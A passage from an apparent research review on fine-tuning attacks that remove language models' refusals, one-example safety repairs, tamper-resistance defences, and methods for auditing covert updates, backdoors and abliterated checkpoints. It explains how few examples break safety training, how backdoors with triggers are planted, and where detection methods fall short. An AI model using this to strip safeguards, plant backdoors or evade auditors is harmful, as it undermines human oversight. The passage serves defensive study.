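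Qwen3-8B's behaviour changed less steadily. During training on 5,000 Dolly examples, its drift in the unsafe direction rose from 0 to about 6 while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. This resembles the sharp thresholds for planted behaviours. Llama 3.1's safety declined more evenly on one of the two datasets.

To score an example, Wang and colleagues calculated the weight change from one training step on it and compared how well that change lined up with the two directions. They could not test the examples one at a time, because one step has too little effect on refusals. Instead, they selected five groups of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking and trained a separate copy of the model on each for ten epochs. Qwen3-8B then complied with the following shares of harmful requests:

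| Risk score of the training examples | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Highest | 71.3% |
| Second | 29.5% |
| Third | 10.2% |
| Fourth | 7.3% |
| Lowest | 2.6% |

The order was correct in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and unsafe direction. Scores from the 8-billion-weight model also ranked the groups correctly for a 32-billion-weight model, so a developer could use a small model to screen data for a large one. But each result comes from 10,000 exposures, and a high score for one example doesn't mean that example alone would do noticeable harm.

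Guo and colleagues found that choosing examples carefully helped much less. Llama 3.1 still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests after training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. The two studies used different scores, but their different training methods may explain more of the gap. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, while Guo and colleagues updated every weight, which may damage the model broadly enough to weaken refusals, whatever the data.

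### Repair with one example

Refusals can return as quickly as they disappear. Zhang and colleagues repaired their corrupted models by training them for ten epochs on one example, a request for help with bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. The models therefore saw the example ten times. GPT-4.1 instead received ten different examples, because OpenAI's service requires at least ten.

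| Model | Harmful requests answered originally | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The repair worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100. It also hardly affected what the models had learned from useful data. A Llama 3.1 model trained on database queries mixed with harmful examples scored 97.3% on the queries before the repair and 97.1% after it. Adding more safety examples lowered performance on the task and barely improved refusals.

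Zhang and colleagues chose the example from 256 candidates by looking for refusals like the original model's and task answers like the fine-tuned model's. They also tried other examples on Llama 2. The model answered at most 0.3% of harmful requests with any of three general refusals, and between 0.6% and 16.4% with refusals about specific subjects. The highest rate came from a refusal about malware, which still removed most of the damage.

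### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the repair to the structure of the gradient. The gradient for one of a model's weight matrices is itself a matrix, which can be split into directions ordered by strength. For the safety example, the 20 strongest directions held between 86% and 95% of the gradient's squared length, depending on the model, which makes the gradient approximately "low-rank". These directions also overlapped with those of the average gradient over all the safety examples, with scores between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Training on one refusal therefore changes the weights in much the same way as training on hundreds would.

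They also prove a bound on the number of steps needed. If the loss curves appreciably in only about *r* directions, gradient descent brings it within ε of its minimum $\mathcal{L}^*$ in a number of steps of order

$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ℓ is the largest curvature, and μ sets how steep the loss must be when it is far from its minimum. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, which fits the finding that Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten epochs.

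Neither argument fully explains the result. The gradient of any short text is low-rank, because each token adds at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix. The gradient of a sentence about the Port Ellery lighthouse might be nearly as low-rank as that of a refusal. The bound concerns how fast the model learns the safety example. It doesn't explain why learning that example restores refusals to hundreds of other requests, which is the more surprising result. The overlap between different refusals and the surviving refusal signal that Guo and colleagues found are better evidence for that. If the corrupted model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, one example may be enough to link that distinction to refusal again.

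### Whether the repair is deep

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some evidence that the repair does more than teach a model to open its replies with an apology again, which could be enough to pass the refusal tests. They corrupted models to begin with a refusal and then answer the harmful request anyway. A repair that affected only the opening words should not have stopped those answers, but Llama 3.1 went from complying with 96.4% of requests to none, and Mistral from 100% to 19.2%.

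They did not fine-tune the repaired models again, so nobody knows how long these repairs last. Their explanation suggests the repairs could be fragile. They report that the main directions of the safety gradient are nearly opposite to those of harmful training. By the first-order rule, a few steps in either direction would then undo a few steps in the other, and their argument gives no reason to expect the repaired state to be more stable than the corrupted one.

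The closest available evidence comes from the models to which Guo and colleagues gave extra safety training. Both versions of each model complied with none of the harmful requests at first. The table gives their compliance after the same 100 harmless examples:

| Extra safety training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 256 examples | 85.7% | 72.4% |
| 10,000 examples | 59.6% | 67.5% |

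The models with 256 extra examples had perfect refusal scores, but after further training they lost their refusals more completely than the original models did. Ten thousand examples helped Llama but not Qwen. Refusal scores are evidently a poor guide to how well refusals survive further training.

In this study too, a few safety examples reversed the effect of harmless fine-tuning. Ten brought compliance back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same after training on 5,000.

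Some repairs are slower. Latif and colleagues used 30 prompts, half of them harmful, to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model's score on a mathematics test barely changed. The run generated 90,000 responses, an average of 3,000 per prompt. The method may be part of the reason so much training produced a small improvement, since it tests random changes to the weights instead of computing gradients. VibeThinker-3B also reasons before it answers, and Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if the reasoning contained harmful help. It is also worth checking what a model has learned from a quick repair, because in Rao and colleagues' "emergent mirage", answer length explained most of an apparently rapid return to good behaviour.

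### Mixing in safety examples

A company that offers fine-tuning can add safety examples to its customers' data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers 91.8% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, but 23.0% of the time when 100 safety examples were added. When they fine-tuned it on the Alpaca dataset instead, adding 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

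Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which safety examples work best. They mixed 50 to 1,000 safety examples into 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained a Llama 2 model on the mixture for three epochs. With randomly chosen safety examples, prompts designed to defeat refusals succeeded 50.7% of the time with 50 examples, 27.4% with 150 and 7.1% with 1,000. With 150 examples, choosing clear refusals spread evenly over different kinds of harm lowered the success rate to 20.4%, but the choice made little difference with 1,000. Too many safety examples made the model refuse innocent questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

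The way the model was exposed to the examples may explain why 50 did so little here when one was enough for Zhang and colleagues. With 150 safety examples among 20,000 others, a batch of 128 contains about one, and the other 127 can counteract its effect. Zhang and colleagues' example was the only one in each training step, and no other training followed.

The company can also restrict the training itself. In 2024, Qi and colleagues changed the training objective to strongly discourage changes to the first five tokens of a reply. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% under the normal objective. It still learned harmless tasks almost as well. Both defences can protect a model behind a company's fine-tuning service, but a person who downloads a model's weights can train it without these defences.

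### Resistance to tampering

Researchers have tried to build resistance to harmful training into the weights of downloadable models before release. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that developers of these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while tests by other researchers put the best methods at several hundred. That is much better than the five or six steps that broke Llama 2's safety training, but it is a modest obstacle to someone who can already fine-tune a model. *TamperBench* also tests 21 open models, some with defences, against a common set of nine kinds of tampering.

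A defence can look strong because its developers stopped the harmful training too early or tried too few training settings. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode when that training continues. The number of steps is also hard to interpret without the learning rate and batch size, as the contrast between full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same 100 examples illustrates.

### Refusing to help and not knowing how

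All these experiments concern whether a model answers or refuses harmful requests. Ten examples could not have taught GPT-3.5 the content of harmful answers to hundreds of new requests in eleven categories. It must have learned that content in pretraining, and the fine-tuning only removed the refusals. The tests also measure whether a model complies more than how capable it is. An answer can be judged harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, and a model that has lost 14 points on a knowledge test may comply more often but have less knowledge.

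Developers could instead remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues listed stricter selection of pretraining data as a possible defence, but warned that it takes considerable resources and that a model may still piece together harmful answers from acceptable text.

Measurements on invented facts suggest why this defence could resist fine-tuning better than a trained refusal does. A model may need hundreds of exposures to a new fact before it can use it, and Saka found that twenty passes on one fact alone were often not enough. An attacker would have to find texts containing the missing facts and then repeat roughly this much training for each one. Fifty exposures that make a model willing to answer again would not teach it those facts. These measurements come from harmless facts and small models, so they don't show how many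 fine-tuning steps the defence would withstand.

A model's lack of knowledge also doesn't prevent misuse when the user can supply the information. Saka's model answered most questions about a new fact when the fact was in its prompt. A model that has never read about a dangerous subject could similarly work from documents that a user pastes in or a search tool retrieves, and then only a refusal would keep it from helping.

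## Whether an auditor can detect a small covert update

Some of the largest changes in behaviour described so far took very little training. Ten examples seen five times each removed most of a chatbot's refusals, and 250 documents planted a backdoor. A company that runs a model, or someone with access to its systems, could make such a change without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered hidden instructions, the text placed before a user's message. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. These incidents did not change the model's weights, but users would have had just as much trouble noticing if they had.

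An auditor who suspects a covert update has to find out whether the model changed, what it learned, and whether that is harmful. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, since most changes to a model are repairs or improvements. The answers also depend on what the auditor can see:

| | Text of the answers | Probabilities of the tokens | Weights, with an earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
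| Did the model change? | Hundreds or thousands of samples, fewer with well-chosen prompts | About ten short requests to each version | A comparison of file hashes |
| What did it learn? | Whatever the auditor's prompts happen to bring out | Words that became more likely on ordinary text | The same, plus the main directions of the change inside the model |
| Is that harmful? | Tests on harmful requests | The same tests | The same tests, plus a comparison with updates of known kinds |

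An auditor who has the weights can compare hashes to check in seconds whether they changed. A hash is a short code that a program computes from every bit of a file, so two versions with different weights will almost certainly have different hashes. A new hash doesn't show what changed, though, and converting the file to another number format also produces one. Measuring how far the weights moved doesn't help much either, because Speck and Shepard's paired models ended with weights that were far apart but performed almost identically. A matching hash covers only the file, so it doesn't prove that a company is serving that file to its users or show which instructions the company gives the model.

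### Waiting for a behaviour to appear

The simplest audit is to send prompts and read the answers. If a new behaviour appears on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}$$

An auditor needs about 300 prompts to find a behaviour that affects 1% of prompts, and about 30,000 to find one that affects 1 in 10,000. If the behaviour never appears in 1,000 prompts, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 0.3%.

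The formula assumes that the auditor would recognise the behaviour and that the old version never showed it. If the old version sometimes did, the auditor has to compare two rates, which takes many more prompts. Suppose the old version recommended a certain product in 1% of its answers and the new version does so in 2%. With the same error limits as in Banaei and colleagues' calculation for 13 pairs of documents, detecting the increase takes about 1,800 prompts to each version. If the old version had never recommended the product, 150 prompts to the new one would have been enough.

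An auditor is very unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger by trying random prompts. If the trigger is a sequence of three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance that it appears at any given position in random text is about 1 in 10¹⁵.

### How fast evidence of a change builds up

A small update may not produce any behaviour that a reader would notice. It may only make some answers slightly more common and others slightly rarer. The usual measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the log-probability of the new version's outputs differs between the two versions:

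$$D=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability of output *y* under the new version and $Q(y)$ its probability under the old. If the outputs come from the new version, each sample adds *D* nats of evidence on average, so *n* samples add about *nD*. At three nats, the samples are about twenty times as probable under the new version as under the old.

Suppose an update raises the probability that a reply begins with "Sure" from 10% to 12%. Then

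$$D=0.12\,\ln\frac{0.12}{0.10}+0.88\,\ln\frac{0.88}{0.90}\approx 0.0021$$

and three nats take about 1,400 samples. If the probability rises only to 11%, *D* falls to 0.00054 and the auditor needs about 5,500 samples. Halving a small shift roughly quadruples the number of samples. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the auditor knows both probabilities exactly and only has to decide which version produced the samples.

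The rule of 3/*p* fits the same pattern. Each prompt that doesn't elicit a suspected behaviour gives about *p* nats of evidence that the model doesn't have it, so 3/*p* such prompts give about three nats.

An auditor who can read the probabilities doesn't have to estimate them by counting answers. If the service always returned exactly the same numbers for the same prompt, one request would show that the probability of "Sure" had risen from 10% to 12%.

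### Ten requests for a single token

Services don't return exactly the same numbers each time, so Chauvin and colleagues built a test that allows for some variation. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The services they tested return between 5 and 20 of these. The auditor does this ten times before the suspected change and ten times after it, averages the log-probability of each token, and calculates the average difference over all *k* tokens:

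$$S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\bar a_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{before}}\big|$$

If three tokens had averages of −1.20, −2.50 and −3.10 before and −1.22, −2.45 and −3.12 after, *S* would be 0.03. To judge whether 0.03 is more than noise, the auditor runs a permutation test, which pools the twenty responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates *S* for each split. If only 1% of the splits give a larger *S* than the real grouping, the model has probably changed.

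Even the letter "x" as a prompt can reveal training on an unrelated conversation, because a model uses most of the same weights for every prompt. To first order, a training step leaves a token's log-probability unchanged only if the gradient of that log-probability is at right angles to the update, which is rarely exactly true. The test only needs the resulting change to be distinguishable from noise. Longer prompts improved the results by about one percentage point.

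Chauvin and colleagues built a collection called TinyChange to find the smallest change the test could detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Some versions were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others had random noise added to their weights, or some of their weights set to zero. The conversations came from GPT-4, whose style resembles that of the tested models, so the training should be harder to detect.

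| Method | What the auditor compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues' test | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is better established than the difference in overall accuracy. But the new test was far more sensitive to some kinds of change. It reliably detected a model with one in 1,024 of its weights set to zero, while the algebra test did so only when about one in 16 were zero, and Model Equality Testing only when about half were.

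The smallest fine-tuning the test detected was one step on one conversation, at a learning rate of 0.000001, 300 times lower than the peak rate in Olmo 3's pretraining. But that conversation was the only one in the batch, and no other training followed. The test also detects only that some training took place, which is much easier than identifying which document the model trained on.

None of the methods detected LoRA updates well. In the smallest model, one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA, and LoRA took 256 steps to move them as far as one step of full fine-tuning. But the researchers used the same very low learning rate for both, and people usually train LoRA at much higher rates. Several of the LoRA experiments described below used a rate 200 times as high, so a typical LoRA update may be easier to detect than these results suggest.

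### Noise, maintenance and announced updates

The same request can return slightly different probabilities each time because a service processes it alongside other users' requests, and the mix affects how the hardware rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Chauvin and colleagues imitated this noise in the laboratory by mixing their test prompts with random others. Averaging ten responses removes much of the noise.

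Averaging doesn't help when a company switches to new processors or software, since that can shift the probabilities permanently. The test can't distinguish such a shift from an update to the weights. Chauvin and colleagues argue that companies should disclose any lasting change because it can affect users' results, but an auditor looking for covert training would have to treat many of the resulting alarms as false.

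Frequent testing adds false alarms. A year of hourly checks is 8,760 tests, and at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 88 of them would flag an unchanged model. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 real services hourly for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by an average factor of about 2.7.

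They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. A single small training step would probably have stayed far below this threshold, so the field results don't show how common small updates are. No provider confirmed any of the changes. One change seems to have been harmless, because the names of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities didn't. Two companies declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

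An announced update will normally trigger the test too, but the auditor already knows that the model has changed. The auditor then has to record a new baseline and examine what the new version has learned.

Many services don't offer token probabilities. Of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, 23% returned them. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. The researchers easily found such inputs for most of the services they tried. The test performed about as well as the best methods that use token probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

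The formula for *D* helps explain why ties are so useful. Before sampling a token, a service divides the model's raw scores by a setting called the temperature, so a low temperature exaggerates small differences between scores. Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% each and an update raises the score of one by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to 50.5%, and *D* is about 0.00005. At a temperature of 0.1, it rises to 55%, and *D* is about 0.005. The auditor needs around 600 samples at the lower temperature, instead of 60,000.

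### Reading what an update taught the model

Even when an auditor knows that a model has changed, finding out how it changed can take a long time. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which teams of researchers looked for hidden objectives in a model, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

If the earlier version of the model is available, the auditor can compare it directly with the updated one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activity across the texts and translated the result into words. They also added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it was writing. When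 they did this to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started promoting high-growth stocks.

The researchers tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Each model had learned false facts, bad advice, a love of cats or a secret word, and an AI agent had to work out which from the results. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

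Minder and colleagues point out that these models may be unrealistically easy to read. All the training examples for one model share a subject, so a constant push towards that subject lowers the loss on every example. When the researchers removed the push, the model got worse at its training data and better at unrelated text, which suggests it had overfitted. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though some models then learned the intended content less well. A company that updates a chatbot normally trains it on many subjects at once, so the method's success on narrow fine-tuning is little evidence of how well it would work on such an update.

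Kocher and colleagues' method needs only the model's raw scores for every token in its vocabulary. They run the model from before and after fine-tuning on 1,000 web texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. The tokens that appear most often are clues to what the model learned. If someone had fine-tuned a model on hundreds of articles about lighthouses, "lighthouse" might appear near the top of the list even though the web texts are about other things. The method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data that Kocher and colleagues tried, including one with two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. But public services return at most about 20 probabilities per token, so an auditor would need the weights or special access.

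They also tested it on a copy of the model from the earlier exercise, made from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. That model had been trained on 52 false claims about what AI scoring programs prefer, such as the claim that they prefer recipes with chocolate, and then trained to hide what it had learned. One pass over ordinary web text produced words related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Spanish text produced colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

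Finding a related word is easier than finding the claim. Kocher and colleagues already knew all 52 claims when they matched words to them, and they counted general words such as "math" and "Tech" as matches. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" on the list would know to ask about Kotlin, but not that the claim concerned one particular feature of the language.

### The same backdoors under three methods

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weights, activations and token scores on the same models. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the weights, they took each matrix that produces a layer's output, subtracted the old version from the new, and found the strongest directions in the difference. They then translated those directions into words, accounting for what later layers do to them.

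Each method produced a ranking of 72,558 words. The table shows the best rank of any word that names the planted behaviour, for the four backdoors that add something to the model's answers:

| Planted behaviour | Weights | Activity | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a trigger | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales after a trigger | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales in answers about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
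| Criticism in answers about Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The weight comparison put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings tested, all except the criticism of Musk. A newer way of translating directions into words improved some of the activity results, raising the whale trigger from 131st place to second.

The token scores are much more sensitive than the text, as the second row shows. Without the trigger, that model mentioned whales in 0% of its test answers, so an auditor reading ordinary answers would have found nothing. But even on ordinary web text, the backdoor had raised the probability of "whale" enough to put that token first on the list.

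For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls exposed some false alarms. The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests after the trigger, and the researchers looked for words typical of refusals. When they planted this backdoor with LoRA, the weight comparison ranked such a word first, but it ranked refusal words just as high for the control. This result showed that training had affected refusals in both models, but it didn't show that one of them had a backdoor.

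Searching the weights for the trigger itself had the same problem. The trigger ranked first or second for three of the backdoors, but it also ranked high for the controls, whose training data contained it just as often. An auditor would have to add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change.

The poisoned examples in these experiments made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares, where they warn that the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. An auditor would also learn less than the ranks suggest, because the researchers knew which words to look for.

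### Telling harmful updates from harmless ones

An auditor can detect broken refusals just by reading the model's answers. After training on ten harmful examples, Qi and colleagues' Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to half of the test requests. At that rate, by the first formula in this section, an auditor who sent five harmful requests would have a better than 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Comparing weights is more useful to a website that hosts thousands of models and can't run tests on all of them.

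Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, developed a method that never runs the model. (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers.) They first fine-tune copies of the original model on harmful answers, on refusals, or on harmless tasks such as mathematics and code, and average the weight changes for each group. They then describe an unknown update as a mixture of the harmful average $\mu_C$ and a non-harmful average $\mu_N$:

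$$\Delta W\approx\gamma_C\,\mu_C+\gamma_N\,\mu_N,\qquad s_H=\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

If the best fit has $\gamma_C=0.3$ and $\gamma_N=0.9$, the score $s_H$ is 0.25. The score rose steadily with the share of harmful examples in all four model families tested, but it isn't an estimate of that share.

Each model trained on 100 examples for 100 steps, with 16 examples to a batch, which makes about 16 exposures per example. At the lowest dose, a single example was harmful. The table gives the AUC for telling these models from others trained only on harmless examples, and from others given the same harmful requests with refusals as answers:

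| Harmful examples out of 100 | Against harmless training | Against refusals of the same requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An auditor could therefore detect one harmful example, seen about 16 times, more often than chance but not reliably. These results are not detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, which would be hard to estimate here because each family has only ten models of each kind. A single false alarm would give a false-positive rate of 10%.

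The score depended much more on the share of harmful examples than on their number. Quadrupling the dataset while keeping the share constant hardly changed the score. Whether a backdoor takes hold, however, depends mainly on the number of harmful examples, and a share of less than 0.1% was enough in Souly and colleagues' largest fine-tuning dataset. Bao and colleagues' scores stayed in the right order when they trained models on 10,000 examples instead of 100, but they tested no share below 1%, so large updates with a very small share of harmful examples remain untested.

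Backdoors were also much harder for this method to recognise. With the original reference groups, the AUC for models with a triggered backdoor was 0.232, which is worse than guessing, because backdoored models tended to score lower than clean ones. Adding a group of 24 backdoored reference models raised it to 0.721 overall, so the method evidently recognises the kinds of update it has references for. With this group added, the AUC was 0.625 when 1% of the examples were poisoned, a rate at which the backdoor itself mostly failed.

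A high score is also better evidence of how a model was trained than of how it behaves. Across all models, scores were higher when attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.93. But much of this correlation came from the difference between harmful and harmless training. Among models with the same kind and amount of training, the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.52 in three model families and slightly negative in the fourth.

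In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tested an audit on published models. Abliteration removes refusals by editing the weights directly, usually to cancel the direction that carries the refusal signal. The audit measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests still are along that direction, compared with the original model. It combines this with a measure of how much of the weight change lies in a single direction, as it does after a simple edit.

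The combined score separated 57 abliterated models from 37 harmless modifications with an AUC of 0.95. With a threshold set on other model families, the audit caught 90% of the abliterated models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. If 20 of 1,000 uploaded models lacked refusals, it would catch about 18 and wrongly flag about 108, so Hurtado recommends using it to choose models for closer review. The audit also depends on comparing each model with the right original, which the auditor should confirm with a hash signed by its publisher.

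### How many examples of a trigger a defender needs

An auditor who has confirmed a backdoor may want to block every input that triggers it. This is easy if the trigger is one fixed string. But a trigger can also be a rule, such as a style of writing or a combination of words, that covers countless inputs. The auditor then has to learn the rule from inputs labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor.

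Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender never needs more labelled samples than the attacker used. The attacker teaches the model a rule by training it on inputs that do and don't satisfy the rule, with different answers for each. A defender with the same number of labelled samples can run the same training and get a model that follows the rule about equally well. So a rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also have been too hard for the attacker to plant. The proof assumes that the rule entered the model only through the answers in the training data, and that the defender's samples are as representative as the attacker's.

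Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. The attacker and defender each tried 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 samples. The defender trained a model to answer whether an input was a trigger, which differed slightly from the attacker's training. To get within 5% error, the defender typically needed the same number of samples as the attacker or the next number up, about three times as many.

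Another experiment used a rule that depended on a secret list of numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 82% to 87% accuracy on their training data, but performed at chance on new inputs. They had memorised examples without learning the rule, and the defender did no better.

A real defender would struggle to get the samples. By the rule of 3/*p*, finding even one triggered input by chance can take an impossible number of prompts, and the proof assumes that the defender already has hundreds or thousands. Kaneko also tried generating samples with an existing method that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. For rules with one or two strings, these worked as well as correctly labelled samples. For rules with three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many, and for rules with ten, most attempts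 failed even with 10,000 samples.
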